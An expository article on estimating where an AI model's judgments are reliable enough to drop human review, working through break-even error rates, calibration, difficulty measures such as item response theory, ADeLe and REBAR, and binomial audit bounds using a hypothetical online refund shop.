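# Estimating where an AI model's judgments will be reliable before granting it autonomy

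## What is being estimated, and for which decision

Organisations that use AI models to decide cases (which insurance claims to pay, which posts to remove, which code changes to accept) often begin by having a person check each decision. Dropping the check saves time and money but removes the last chance to catch an error before it takes effect. Before dropping it, an organisation therefore needs to estimate how often the model will be wrong on the cases it will actually handle. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have developed several ways to do this, all of which depend on a few definitions. The decision itself depends on a short calculation.

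### A shop that wants to stop checking refunds

A customer writes to an online shop that a vase arrived cracked, attaches a photograph and asks for a refund. A model reads the message, the photograph and the order history, then approves or refuses the refund. An employee checks each decision before the shop pays any refund. The shop is considering whether to end these checks.

Each approval or refusal is a *judgment*, meaning a model's decision on one case that can be scored right or wrong. A *false approval* means paying a claim the shop should have refused, and a *false refusal* means turning away a customer whose vase really is cracked. The *environment* is the stream of claims the model will receive, the tools it can use (here, the ability to send money), and the consequences of its errors. Ending the check would be an *autonomy grant*, which is permission for the model's judgments to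 take effect without human review, within stated limits.

Limiting which cases a model decides alone can remove much of the risk. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper *Workers' Daily*, quotes a law professor, Wu Shenkuo, who proposes that shopping platforms let software screen ordinary small claims and send large orders, new accounts and frequent claimants to human reviewers. The proposal responds to buyers who have begun to send AI-generated pictures of damage. A court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud who had faked photographs of rotting durians, collected more than 100 refunds and resold the intact fruit. Lu, in *China consumers use AI to alter product photos*, describes similar complaints from sellers around the November shopping festival. It is unclear how common the practice is elsewhere; Practical Ecommerce, a trade publication, knew of no credible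 figures for the United States. If a shop tested its model only on older claims, such pictures are a *distribution shift*, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and those it handles in use.

Many models attach a confidence score to each judgment. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches the observed frequency of being right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the claims it judges at 90% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right judgments above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right judgment has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that is right on 98% of claims and reports 98% confidence on every one has perfect calibration but no discrimination, so its scores can't help identify the 2% of claims it got wrong.

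### Average accuracy, the chance of error on one case, and severity

A model's average accuracy depends on the environment it is used in, and it can hide large differences between kinds of cases. Suppose nine in ten of the shop's claims concern clothing, where the model errs 0.5% of the time, and the rest concern ceramics, where it errs 15.5% of the time. The average error rate is 2%, which describes neither group. To judge a particular claim, the shop needs the probability of error given everything it can see about that claim. A confidence score estimates that probability only if it refers to the decision at stake. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the example of software that reads bank statements, which can assign high confidence to each piece of text and still put an amount in the wrong column, debit or credit.

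Errors also differ in severity. If a model errs on 2% of claims and all the errors involve $10 T-shirts, the shop loses an average of 20 cents per claim. If they all involve $900 phones, it loses $18. Lonkar proves that a weighted average of quality scores cannot guard against severe errors. If reading amounts carries a tenth of the weight, a system that scores zero on it and perfectly on everything else gets a total of 0.9. The system that misreads every amount therefore outranks one that scores 0.85 throughout. Lonkar's remedy is to set a separate limit for each critical kind of error and use the average only to rank the systems that meet all the limits.

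### The break-even error rate

Let *e* be the model's error rate in the environment, *r* the error rate that remains after human review, *c* the cost of one review and *L* the cost of one error. Without review, a case costs *eL* on average. With review it costs *c* + *rL*, because the shop pays the reviewer and still bears the errors that the reviewer misses or introduces. Autonomy is cheaper when *eL* < *c* + *rL*. Dividing by *L* gives

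*e* < *r* + *c*/*L*.

The right-hand side is the *break-even error rate*, the model error rate at which unreviewed decisions cost as much as reviewed ones. If a review costs $4, an error costs $200 and the reviewer is wrong 1% of the time, the break-even rate is 0.01 + 4/200, or 3%. At that rate, the shop spends $6 per claim with or without review. Without review, a claim costs $4 on average if the model errs 2% of the time, which saves $2, and $10 if it errs 5% of the time, which loses $4.

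Lonkar proves the same condition in terms of when to review. If the software reads an item correctly with probability *q*, reviewing that item is worth the cost only if *q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, a threshold of 97% here. When an error costs less than about $4.04, review is never worth the cost, because even if the model were always wrong, the shop would lose less by accepting its output than by paying someone to check it.

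Applying the rule to each claim can give a better policy than reviewing every claim or none. The model with the 2% average error rate passes the 3% test, and giving it full autonomy would cost $4 per claim. Sending only the ceramics claims to the reviewer would cost an average of $1.50 per claim, of which 90 cents is for errors on clothing and 60 cents is for reviewing the ceramics, which are a tenth of all claims.

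The reviewer's error rate needs measuring as much as the model's does, and it depends on workload. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for AI in software security, warns that approving every action at high volume makes reviewers complacent, and recommends auditing a sample instead. If tired employees at the shop get 5% of claims wrong, the break-even rate rises to 7%, and a fairly poor model becomes the cheaper option. In *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) prove that handing a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. In their experiment, the reviewer accuracy above which handing cases over helped was predicted to be about 93% and measured at between 90% and 95%.

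The errors in that experiment also have unequal costs. The model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. Yu and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a missed warm day costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm three times as much. With a perfect reviewer, a prediction of "safe" should go to review if its chance of being wrong exceeds 1%, and a prediction of "warm" if that chance exceeds 33%. If a false approval costs the shop $200 and a false refusal $50, the same reasoning gives limits of 2% for approvals and 8% for refusals.

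On the river, the method that better distinguished the model's errors from its correct judgments led to worse decisions. An estimator built to predict the model's errors reached an AUROC of 0.889, against 0.869 for the model's own confidence, but decisions based on the estimator had losses equivalent to 0.567 reviews a day, against 0.416 for a simple rule using the confidence. The estimator had to place risks accurately around the 1% limit after training on only 1,195 days, and it sent 44% of days to review, compared with 31% for the simple rule.

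### When errors are irreversible, or someone else pays

Most disagreements about a grant of autonomy are about what to include in *L*. The table holds the cost of review at $4 and the reviewer error rate at 1%, and varies only the cost of an error.

| What an error costs | Cost of an error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The shop reverses the payment cheaply | $20 | 21% |
| The shop loses the refund | $200 | 3% |
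| The error sets off further losses that nobody can undo | $2,000 | 1.2% |
| The decider counts only its own share of a $200 loss | $10 | 41% |

Reversibility depends on the action and its tools, not on who authorises the action (*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, 2026). A shop that holds each refund for a week before releasing the money therefore raises its break-even rate without changing the model. Irreversible actions seem to be rare in current use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) puts them at 0.8% of the actions AI agents took through the company's public interface.

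The last row of the table is worrying because, on a marketplace, the platform may decide the refund while the merchant bears the loss. One clothing seller whom 肖 interviewed spotted signs of a synthetic photograph and refused the claim, but the platform paid the buyer anyway. A platform that bears only $10 of a $200 error would accept a model that is wrong on two claims in five. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the $190 that the merchant loses. Any break-even figure therefore needs a statement of whose losses it includes.

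As *L* grows, *c*/*L* approaches zero and the threshold falls towards the reviewer's own error rate, but never below it. Under this rule, a model that errs less often than the reviewer qualifies for autonomy however harmful an error would be. This assumes that the two make the same kinds of errors, with the same losses, which may not be true. A fraudster who finds one picture that gets past the model can send variants of it to many shops, and, as Practical Ecommerce observes, each further attempt may cost very little.

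Errors can also feed on one another. A false approval enters the customer's record as a genuine claim, and the model reads that record when the customer claims again. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from each unreviewed action rise with the share of actions that go unreviewed. If *a* is that share, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action and *β* the strength of propagation, the cost per action is

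*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*).

The formula leaves out reviewer error. If errors don't propagate (*β* = 0), the cheapest policy is to review everything or nothing. If they do propagate and *h* is smaller than *c*, the cheapest share to leave unreviewed is (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or everything if that exceeds 1. For example, a 1% error rate on $200 claims gives an *h* of $2. If a review costs $4 and *β* = 1, the shop should leave half its claims unreviewed, compared with all of them if errors didn't propagate.

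### Why the uncertainty of the estimate matters

Nobody knows *e*. The shop has an estimate, and two estimates of 2% can deserve quite different treatment.

A shop that cares only about expected cost and has to decide today can use its average estimate of the error rate and ignore the spread, because cost rises in proportion to the error rate. But it can usually wait, and the spread then affects whether an audit is worth paying for. Suppose there is a 75% chance, given the shop's evidence, that the model errs on 1% of claims and a 25% chance that it errs on 7%. The mean is 2.5%, which is under the 3% threshold. Granting autonomy would save $4 per claim at the lower rate and lose $8 at the higher one, for an average saving of $1. An audit that established the true rate would let the shop grant autonomy only if it was 1%, raising the average saving to $3. Over 100,000 claims the difference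 is $200,000, which would pay for a large audit. If the shop were already sure the rate was 2.5%, the audit would be worth nothing, because it would not change the decision.

Irreversible errors strengthen the case for testing a model before granting it autonomy, because the shop cannot undo the damage if the error rate proves too high. Lonkar therefore requires an upper confidence bound on the error rate, a figure the true rate is unlikely to exceed, to fall within the limit. Even a model that makes no errors on 50 randomly chosen claims could, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of up to 5.8%.

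### Scales of autonomy

Engineers were grading automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. The levels of driving automation are a well-known later example. Recent scales for AI agents (models that take actions through software tools) differ mainly in the factors that determine an agent's level of autonomy.

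*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the role left to the user, who may be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent is stuck or wants to do something consequential, while an observer can read the logs and switch the agent off. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from capability and environment, so a strong agent may have to ask before every step and a weak one may run alone on simple tasks. They propose certificates that specify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its technical specification and environment, and that lapse when either changes. To find that level, an evaluator runs the agent alone, then adds human involvement round by round until the success rate reaches a chosen threshold. They don't specify the threshold,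 but for the refund model the break-even calculation would put it at 97%.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, define autonomy by how much a system can do without outside direction. Their scale, adapted from the levels of driving automation, runs from A.0, where the system acts only as its principal dictates, to A.5, where it performs every task without oversight. A.4 is closest to a limited grant of autonomy, because the system acts independently "in certain circumstances" and a person oversees it in all others. A separate scale for consequences, "efficacy", combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it acts in, which can be simulated, mediated by people, or physical. A model that issues refunds directly is hard to place among these environments, because no person mediates its payments and it touches nothing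 physical.

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), written by Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil, focuses on permission. An agent's capability sets the highest level of autonomy it may have, and the organisation chooses a level at or below that by weighing impact, reversibility and who will answer for failures. They object that Feng and colleagues offer no procedure for weighing consequences, but their own flowchart depends on the question "Is the risk acceptable?", which they leave to a company's existing risk questionnaires. A scale by Mirsky, described in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), is closer to the estimation problem because moving from level 2 to level 3 requires an agent to recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand over to a person. This ability is what we called discrimination when discussing the refund model.

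### Two environments with the same accuracy

Two hypothetical shops use the same model, which judges 1,000 claims a day at each shop and is right 98% of the time at both. The returns shop pays only for goods that come back. Its warehouse opens every parcel within a day, and wrongly refused customers complain just as quickly. Each error costs $20 to correct. The refund-only shop lets customers keep the goods, so a false approval produces no evidence of the error, and each one costs $200.

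The model has the same average accuracy in both environments, with an error rate of 2%. They still count as different environments because an environment includes the consequences of errors, which here give break-even error rates of 21% and 3%. The model's error rate is below both.

If faked photographs then push the error rate to 8%, the returns shop will count 80 errors the next day instead of 20. It will have time to investigate, because 8% is still well below its threshold. The refund-only shop will lose $16 per claim, which is $10 more than review would cost, or $10,000 a day. If its next audit is in three months, it will by then have lost about $900,000 more than review would have cost.

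In the meantime, the shop's own records may make the model look more accurate than it is, because only refused customers complain. If 15 of the original 20 daily errors were false approvals, the shop would have seen only the other five and concluded that the model was 99.5% accurate.

The refund-only shop's decisions also barely fit the definition of a judgment, which requires that someone can score the decision. A lawyer 肖 interviewed explained that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which may destroy the evidence of a forgery. Months later, it may be impossible to score the decision. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists reversible actions and an independent check of measured quality among the conditions that justify more autonomy. The refund-only shop has neither, unlike the returns shop, which has both. It could add a check by asking a random sample of claimants to return the goods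 before it pays them, though this would cost postage and lose some goodwill.

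## What makes an environment hard for a particular model

The refund model errs on 0.5% of clothing claims and 15.5% of ceramics claims. Another model, or an employee who once worked in a pottery, might find ceramics claims the easier kind, so difficulty depends on both the case and the model. *Difficulty for a model*, written *d*(*m*, *x*), is the probability that model *m* errs on case *x*. The model's error rate in an environment is the average of *d*(*m*, *x*) over the cases that arrive. The shop's environment therefore gets harder for its model when a larger share of claims concern ceramics, even if no single claim has become harder.

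A single case can have a probability of error because many models answer the same question differently from one run to the next, or when the wording changes slightly. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" and succeeds at "3913 + 92 =". If a model always gives the same answer, the probability has to refer to a group of cases that share a description, and it depends on the description chosen. The shop's 15.5% covers all ceramics, for example, but separate figures for plates and vases might be 5% and 30%.

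### Errors that no model could avoid

Suppose 100 claims arrive with identical evidence, and 90 are honest and 10 fraudulent. The best policy is to approve them all, which is wrong 10% of the time. A model that refuses a quarter of them at random is wrong 30% of the time, because on average it approves 7.5 fraudulent claims and refuses 22.5 honest ones. In general,

*d*(*m*, *x*) = *u*(*x*) + *a*(*m*, *x*),

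where *u*(*x*) is the error rate of the best possible decision given the evidence (statisticians call it the Bayes error) and *a*(*m*, *x*) is the error that this model adds. In the example they are 10 and 20 percentage points.

A better model can remove only the 20 points. To reduce the other 10, the shop has to collect more evidence, such as a second photograph or the vase itself. Knowing which part of the error is larger therefore helps the shop decide whether to pay for a stronger model.

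Disagreement among experts also sets a minimum error rate. If one in five experienced employees would refuse a claim that the other four would approve, a model that sides with the majority will still be marked wrong 20% of the time when the "right" answer comes from one employee chosen at random. An incomplete answer key inflates the error rate too. *The Shared Word* (Van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested models and people on Dutch word puzzles, then rechecked the answers marked wrong. Three of the 28 such answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, were valid, compared with one of 79 from the best person who attempted the full test. As a model improves, faults in the key can account for a growing share of its apparent errors.

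### Human difficulty as a guide

People often expect a model to succeed at tasks they find easy themselves. Zhou and colleagues tested this expectation on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, unscrambled anagrams, named cities, answered science questions and transformed pieces of text. The researchers measured difficulty by features such as the number of carried digits in a sum or the number of letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert each measure into the percentage of people that respondents expected to fail.

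The models made more errors on cases that humans find harder, so human difficulty was a useful guide on average. But the models were unreliable even on easy cases. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct at the easiest level of any task, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on medium and hard cases. The clearest exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

Those models are several generations old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering. The Dutch puzzles provide more recent evidence. Each puzzle has three clues to different meanings of one word, and three people attempted each of the 200 test puzzles. The table groups the puzzles by how many of the three people solved them.

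| People who solved the puzzle | Number of puzzles | GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Both models do better on the puzzles that people find easier, but the gap between the top and bottom rows shrank from 47.5 points to 22.8. Sol solved most of the puzzles that nobody else solved, and van Noord and Voors found no one common cause when they inspected those puzzles. About half of Sol's errors were on puzzles that at least one person had solved. On puzzles that all three people solved, it erred 4.7% of the time, which would fail the refund shop's 3% threshold. That rate is rough because it represents fewer than three puzzles' worth of errors.

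Other tests show larger mismatches on particular items. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in puzzles where over 80% of people found them, even though the models knew the words. The models' difficulty rankings also agreed more with one another (an average correlation of 0.457) than any model's did with people's, although the two comparisons used different units. If this pattern is general, a second model is a weaker check on the first than the second model's accuracy suggests.

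The mismatch can also favour models. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), strong models beat people by a wide margin on sentences with nested clauses. The gap was smaller on garden-path sentences, which readers initially misinterpret. A deployer who ranked these sentences by human difficulty would misjudge where the model needs help.

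### One company's agents, two kinds of work

Models' reliability is also uneven in expert work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often coding agents finished tasks for the company's researchers without human intervention. Between 1 August and 18 October, the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce a model) for signs of trouble, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

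The time a person would need for a task predicted agents' success less well than the kind of work did. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, a difference of 11 points. The difference between the two kinds of work was 54 points. This comparison is loose because the figures cover different periods and serving code may involve longer tasks than monitoring.

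All these rates describe tasks that researchers chose to give to agents. The rates for the two lengths of task rose from 23% and 13% in March, but The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the rise. Selection also affects the 25% rate, because if researchers kept the hardest serving code for themselves, the agents' success rate across all such code would be lower than 25%.

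### Item response theory

Designers of school and psychological tests separate the ability of the test-taker from the difficulty of the question with *item response theory*. In its common two-parameter form, the probability of success is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*θ* − *b*))),

where *θ* is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the item and *k* controls how steeply success falls as difficulty rises. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%.

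Suppose *k* = 1 and the refund model has an ability of 2. If clothing claims have a difficulty of −3.3 and ceramics claims 0.3, the formula gives error rates of about 0.5% and 15%, close to the shop's figures. A stronger model with an ability of 3 would get 0.2% of clothing claims and 6.3% of ceramics claims wrong. Its average error rate would fall from 2% to 0.8%, but ceramics would still fail the 3% test.

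A statistician estimates these numbers by collecting the results of many test-takers on many items and choosing the abilities and difficulties that make those results most likely. Only the difference *θ* − *b* affects the prediction, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

The simple version gives each item one difficulty for all test-takers. If *k* is also the same for every item, all test-takers must find the same items hard, which "papa" contradicts. The curve also approaches 100% success on very easy items. Some models make occasional errors even on the easiest cases, as the older language models did, and fitting them requires an extra parameter that caps the curve below 100%.

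Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, raise two further objections. The estimates shift whenever the pool of tested models grows, which happens constantly in AI. Most versions of the theory also cannot predict success on an item that no model has attempted, which is what a deployer needs to predict.

### ADeLe: rating the demands of each case

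Zhou and colleagues propose an alternative called *ADeLe* (annotated demand levels). It describes what a case requires before any model attempts it, then measures how well a particular model meets those requirements. *Nature* published the work in April 2026, but the figures here come from the 2025 preprint.

The method begins with 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's beliefs. Five cover fields of knowledge. The other two, atypicality and volume, cover other reasons a model might fail. Volume matters because ten easy sums marked as one question are harder than one easy sum, though they need no more mathematical skill. A model that gets each sum right 98% of the time, with independent errors, gets all ten right only 82% of the time. A separate measure records how hard it is to guess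 the answer.

Next, a language model, GPT-4o, rated 16,108 items from 63 tasks on every scale, using written rubrics with three example questions for each level. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than people could have supplied at reasonable cost. On a sample, its agreement with the consensus of five people averaged 0.86, where 1 is perfect. The rubrics probably contributed to this agreement. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that models are poor at estimating how hard students find exam questions, and that larger models converge on shared estimates that don't match the students' experience.

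The researchers then ran 15 language models on all the items and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. To keep other demands from interfering, they used only items on which no other demand was higher than the plotted one. They fitted a logistic curve and defined the model's ability as the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, scored 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences.

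Unlike average accuracy, this ability score should not depend on the mix of test items. Llama answered 62% of the natural-science items correctly. If the test contained 500 copies of each level-5 question, Llama's accuracy would fall below 40%, but its ability score would remain 4.3. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an overview for general readers, notes that the same model can score above 90% on undemanding reasoning tests and below 15% on demanding ones.

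Level 4.3 is too hard for safe operation, however, because the model succeeds there only 50% of the time and the refund shop needs 97%. If the logistic curve had a steepness of 2 per level, the model would reach 97% only at level 2.6 or below. Even there, the fitted curve would be a poor guide if the model persistently made errors on easy cases.

To predict success on individual items, the researchers trained a separate *assessor* for each of the 15 models, using only that model's results. An assessor is a second model that takes an item's ratings and returns the probability that the first model will answer the item correctly. Each assessor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers compared this approach with a random forest that used numerical summaries of the words in each question, and with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model they fine-tuned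 to predict success from the question text.

The table gives averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the accurate ones. Each cell shows discrimination (AUROC) followed by calibration error, which is the average gap between predicted and observed success rates. A calibration error of 0.01 is one percentage point.

| Where the test items came from | Demand ratings | Word summaries | Fine-tuned Llama |
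|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| Tasks absent from training | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| Benchmarks absent from training | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminates as well as the assessor with demand ratings, but it is less well calibrated and took 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, compared with four seconds on a laptop chip for the assessor. Demand ratings have an advantage on unfamiliar tasks. On new benchmarks, an assessor using word summaries did slightly worse than chance, presumably because it had learned which words went with hard questions in the old benchmarks.

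A deployer's own cases most resemble the bottom row, where discrimination fell most for the reasoning models. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, it dropped from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.882 to 0.826. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of this to a shortage of very hard items, which leaves an assessor with too few of a strong model's failures to learn from. Today's models are stronger than o1, so the shortage should be worse for them unless the test set also gets harder.

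Calibration is the other difficulty. An average error of 3.7 points is impressive for unfamiliar material, but it is larger than the 3% error rate the refund shop can tolerate. The average also covers both high and low predictions, while the shop cares mostly about whether predictions of 99% are accurate.

Microsoft states that ADeLe predicts performance with about 88% accuracy for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. That figure is very close to their AUROCs on familiar tasks, 0.882 and 0.870, so Microsoft may be reporting AUROC as accuracy. The distinction matters because predicting success on every item would already be 71% accurate for GPT-4o.

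### Usable information

Kawin Ethayarajh, Yejin Choi and Swabha Swayamdipta define difficulty another way in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2022), by how little the evidence helps a given family of models predict the answer. Encrypting a customer's message destroys none of its information in the usual mathematical sense, because someone with the key can recover every word. But a model without the key can't use that information, so the case becomes harder for it.

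To measure usable information, a researcher trains two copies of a model, one with the evidence and one that learns only how common each answer is. For a case with evidence *x* and right answer *y*, the usable information in bits is

log₂ *p*(*y* given *x*) − log₂ *p*(*y* without *x*).

Low values indicate hard cases. Suppose the shop approves 80% of claims, and the right answer for a particular claim is to approve it. If the evidence raises the model's probability of approval from 80% to 95%, it supplies 0.25 bits. If the evidence lowers that probability to 40%, it supplies −1 bit, which means it misled the model.

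The measure can show that a test is easier than it looks. In one collection of offensive posts, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that 50 potentially offensive words carried most of the information that BERT, an early language model from Google, could use. Most of that information would be missing on a forum where people use coded insults, so a moderator who saw high accuracy on the collection might overestimate how well the model recognises abuse in general.

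Evidence can supply usable information and still leave the model with the wrong answer, so the measure is not an error rate. If the right answer is to refuse a claim and the evidence raises the model's probability of refusal from 20% to 40%, the evidence supplies one bit, but the model still approves the claim. Calculating the measure also requires knowing the right answer, so it can explain why past cases were hard but cannot by itself identify new hard cases. For an autonomy decision, it is most useful for checking whether the test cases depend on clues that the real environment may lack.

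### REBAR: difficulty set in advance

Physical tasks have sources of difficulty that text questions lack, such as weather and bystanders. *REBAR* (Diller, Barnes et al., 2026) rates the difficulty of physical scenarios and gives a robot an "autonomy readiness" score for them. Its demonstration uses a simulated military drone that searches an area for objects such as a mobile radar and reports what it finds. The paper breaks five principles, including reliability and responsibility, into 135 observable results that the drone either achieves or doesn't in a given run.

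Each result has a table that converts conditions into difficulty ratings on a scale up to 100. For identifying vehicles, the conditions are rain, fog, altitude and the time from solar noon. The lowest rating sets the difficulty of the run, so if light rain rates 20, moderate fog 30 and the other conditions more, the run counts as 20. Diller and colleagues reason that a successful run should certify the drone only to the level of the easiest condition.

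The researchers generated 215 configurations, which fell into 12 levels of difficulty. The drone classified civilians, enemy personnel and vehicles well across those levels and usually accomplished its mission. But even at low difficulty, it often marked targets near civilian bystanders when it should have refrained. The researchers conclude that nobody should deploy it where civilians are likely to be present. A single score for overall success would have hidden this reason to withhold autonomy in that kind of environment.

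The difficulty ratings deserve less confidence. They are the same for every agent, so they describe the scenario, while the drone's failure rate shows how hard the scenario is for this drone. Each scene also gets the lowest of its ratings, so thick fog at noon without rain counts as easy. This avoids giving the drone too much credit when it succeeds, but it is misleading when the drone fails, because a failure at "low difficulty" may have happened in a scene that was hard in another respect. The drone's good classification suggests that poor visibility was not the main cause of its failures around bystanders.

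The readiness score can also rise when the drone fails. The score for a group of results is the lowest difficulty rating among those the drone achieved, which leaves out failed results. In the researchers' example, a drone that achieves results rated 30, 50 and 80 scores 30. If it fails the one rated 30, its score rises to 50. A separate "confidence" figure, the share of results achieved, falls from 100% to 67%, so the score is meaningful only alongside that figure.

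### A claim that looks easy

ADeLe and REBAR both estimate difficulty from a description of the case, and descriptions can omit what matters. For example, a customer might request a refund for a $40 vase whose order record includes the words "clearance, sold cracked, no refunds". The right judgment is to refuse. But if the description says only that the message is clear, the photograph shows a crack, and the customer has never asked for a refund before, most people would call this an easy approval, and an assessor might predict a 99.5% chance of success.

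Here the deciding fact is in the evidence and a better model would find it, so the error is part of *a*(*m*, *x*). ADeLe has scales for attention and for identifying relevant information. An annotator that noticed the clause would presumably rate the claim higher on both, but one that missed it would rate the claim easy. If the annotator is a language model, it may well miss the same details as the model that decides the refund.

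Now suppose the vase was sold intact and the customer dropped it. Nothing in the message, photograph or order history shows this, so even with the best rubric, no annotator could tell the claim from an honest one. The error therefore belongs to *u*(*x*).

Both claims are consistent with defining difficulty as a probability of error, because that probability depends on what the right judgment is, not on how the claim looks. But they undermine any estimate based on looks alone. Let *h* be the share of easy-looking claims that hide a deciding fact, and suppose the model errs on all of those and on 0.5% of the rest. The assessor returns 99.5% whatever the value of *h*. If *h* is 0.5%, the error rate among easy-looking claims is about 1%, and the shop can safely stop checking them. If *h* is 5%, the error rate is about 5.5%, and the shop needs to keep checking.

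Fraud makes a high *h* more likely, because anyone inventing a claim has a reason to make it look ordinary. To estimate *h*, the shop would have to sample easy-looking claims and establish the right judgment for each. For the order record, that means reading more carefully, but for the dropped vase, even inspecting the pieces might not settle the question.

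## Auditing a model's errors on labelled cases

An *error audit* scores a model on a sample of labelled cases from the environment where it will work. Each label is the right judgment on that case, established independently of the model. The number of errors then gives an upper bound on the model's error rate, which the refund shop can compare with its break-even rate of 3%.

### Why the sample has to be local

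Accuracy figures from another environment can be badly wrong. Epic Systems, which sells hospital records software, supplies a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model, which hundreds of American hospitals were already using, on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold tested, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, though it raised alerts on 18% of all stays.

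An auditor also has to decide in advance what counts as an error. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a claim of reliability means nothing without a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams and colleagues (2025) asked clinicians to check GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits drawn at random from the records of one San Francisco emergency department. Ten summaries contained inaccuracies, 42 contained invented material, 47 omitted something clinically relevant, and only 33 had none of these faults. The error rate is therefore 10% if only inaccuracies count as errors and 67% if all three faults do. GPT-4 is an old model by now, so these rates are weak evidence about its successors.

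To run an audit, the shop would list every claim that arrived in a recent period, choose some with a random number generator, and run the model on them with the same instructions and records it would have in use. Employees would label the claims without seeing the model's decisions, which might sway them. Random choice matters because convenient samples are unrepresentative. For example, claims that employees escalated are harder than average, and claims that nobody disputed are easier.

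Complaints can't replace this procedure because, as Pan and colleagues observe, organisations rarely record the total number of cases. Twelve complaints about wrongful refusals might represent 0.1% of 12,000 claims or 10% of 120. Pan and colleagues also warn that evidence about a system applies only to the exact configuration tested. If the shop rewrites the model's instructions after the audit, it has to test the affected parts again.

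### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the shop draws *n* claims at random and finds *x* errors. If the true error rate were *e*, the probability of finding *x* errors or fewer would be

Σ C(*n*, *i*) *e*^*i* (1 − *e*)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = 0 to *x*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* claims from *n*. The probability falls as *e* rises. The *exact binomial bound*, also known as the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of *e* at which it reaches 5%. Any higher error rate would produce a sample this good less than one time in 20, so the shop can put the rate below the bound with 95% confidence.

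With no errors, the sum reduces to (1 − *e*)^*n*, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For small rates this is close to 3/*n* (the *rule of three*), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this rule, the shop needs 100 clean claims to bring the bound down to 3%, and the exact formula gives 99.

Few models will get 99 claims right in a row, even if their true error rate is low enough to pass. A larger audit leaves room for some errors. A model that makes six errors in 400 claims, an observed rate of 1.5%, passes with an upper bound of about 2.9%, but a seventh error would raise the bound to 3.3% and fail it. The table shows how often a good model would pass audits of different sizes.

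| Claims labelled | Most errors that still pass | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0 | 37% | 14% |
| 400 | 6 | 89% | 31% |
| 1,600 | 36 | nearly 100% | 79% |

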